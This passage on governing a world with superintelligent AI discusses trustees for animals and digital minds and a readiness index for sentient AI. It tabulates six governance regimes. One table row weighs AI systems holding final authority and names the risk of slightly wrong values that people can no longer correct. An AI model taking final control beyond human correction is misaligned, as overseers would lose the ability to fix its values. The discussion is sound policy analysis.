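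Trustees could speak for beings who have no vote. In Britain, a 2022 law set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which examines how a government policy affects animals but can't block the policy. In *The Sentience Readiness Index*, Rost (2026) suggests that such a body could in principle cover AI systems too. He scored 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for AI that can feel. Britain came first with 49 out of 100, partly because of this law. The scores are rough because a language model helped assign them. As of 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds.

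Any of the regimes could add trustees, but whoever holds power would have to accept limits for the sake of beings who can't vote them out.

| Regime | Main welfare gain | Main welfare risk | Assumption its case rests on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world authority | Ends wars and races, and can protect every being with one law | A cruel or mistaken ruler whom nobody outside can correct | Shared control still works once the authority has superintelligence |
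| Leading project owned by shareholders | Investors in many countries share the profits | People and other beings who own nothing depend on gifts and taxes | Governments can overrule the company and will still respect foreign owners |
| Several powers in balance | Rivals can resist a tyrant and learn from each other's mistakes | War, threats, and pressure to spend less on good lives | Nobody pulls far ahead, and rivals can check each other's promises |
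| Many communities under shared rules | People can leave places that treat them badly | Animals and digital minds who can't leave | The enforcer is strong enough to keep exits open and never exceeds its powers |
| AI systems with the final say | Decisions free of rulers' private interests | Values that are slightly wrong and that nobody can change | People can check what the AI wants before they give up control |
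| Halt or cap below superintelligence | A lower risk of extinction and of mass digital suffering | Lost cures and growth, and lasting surveillance | The danger is large, and states can enforce the limit without abusing it |
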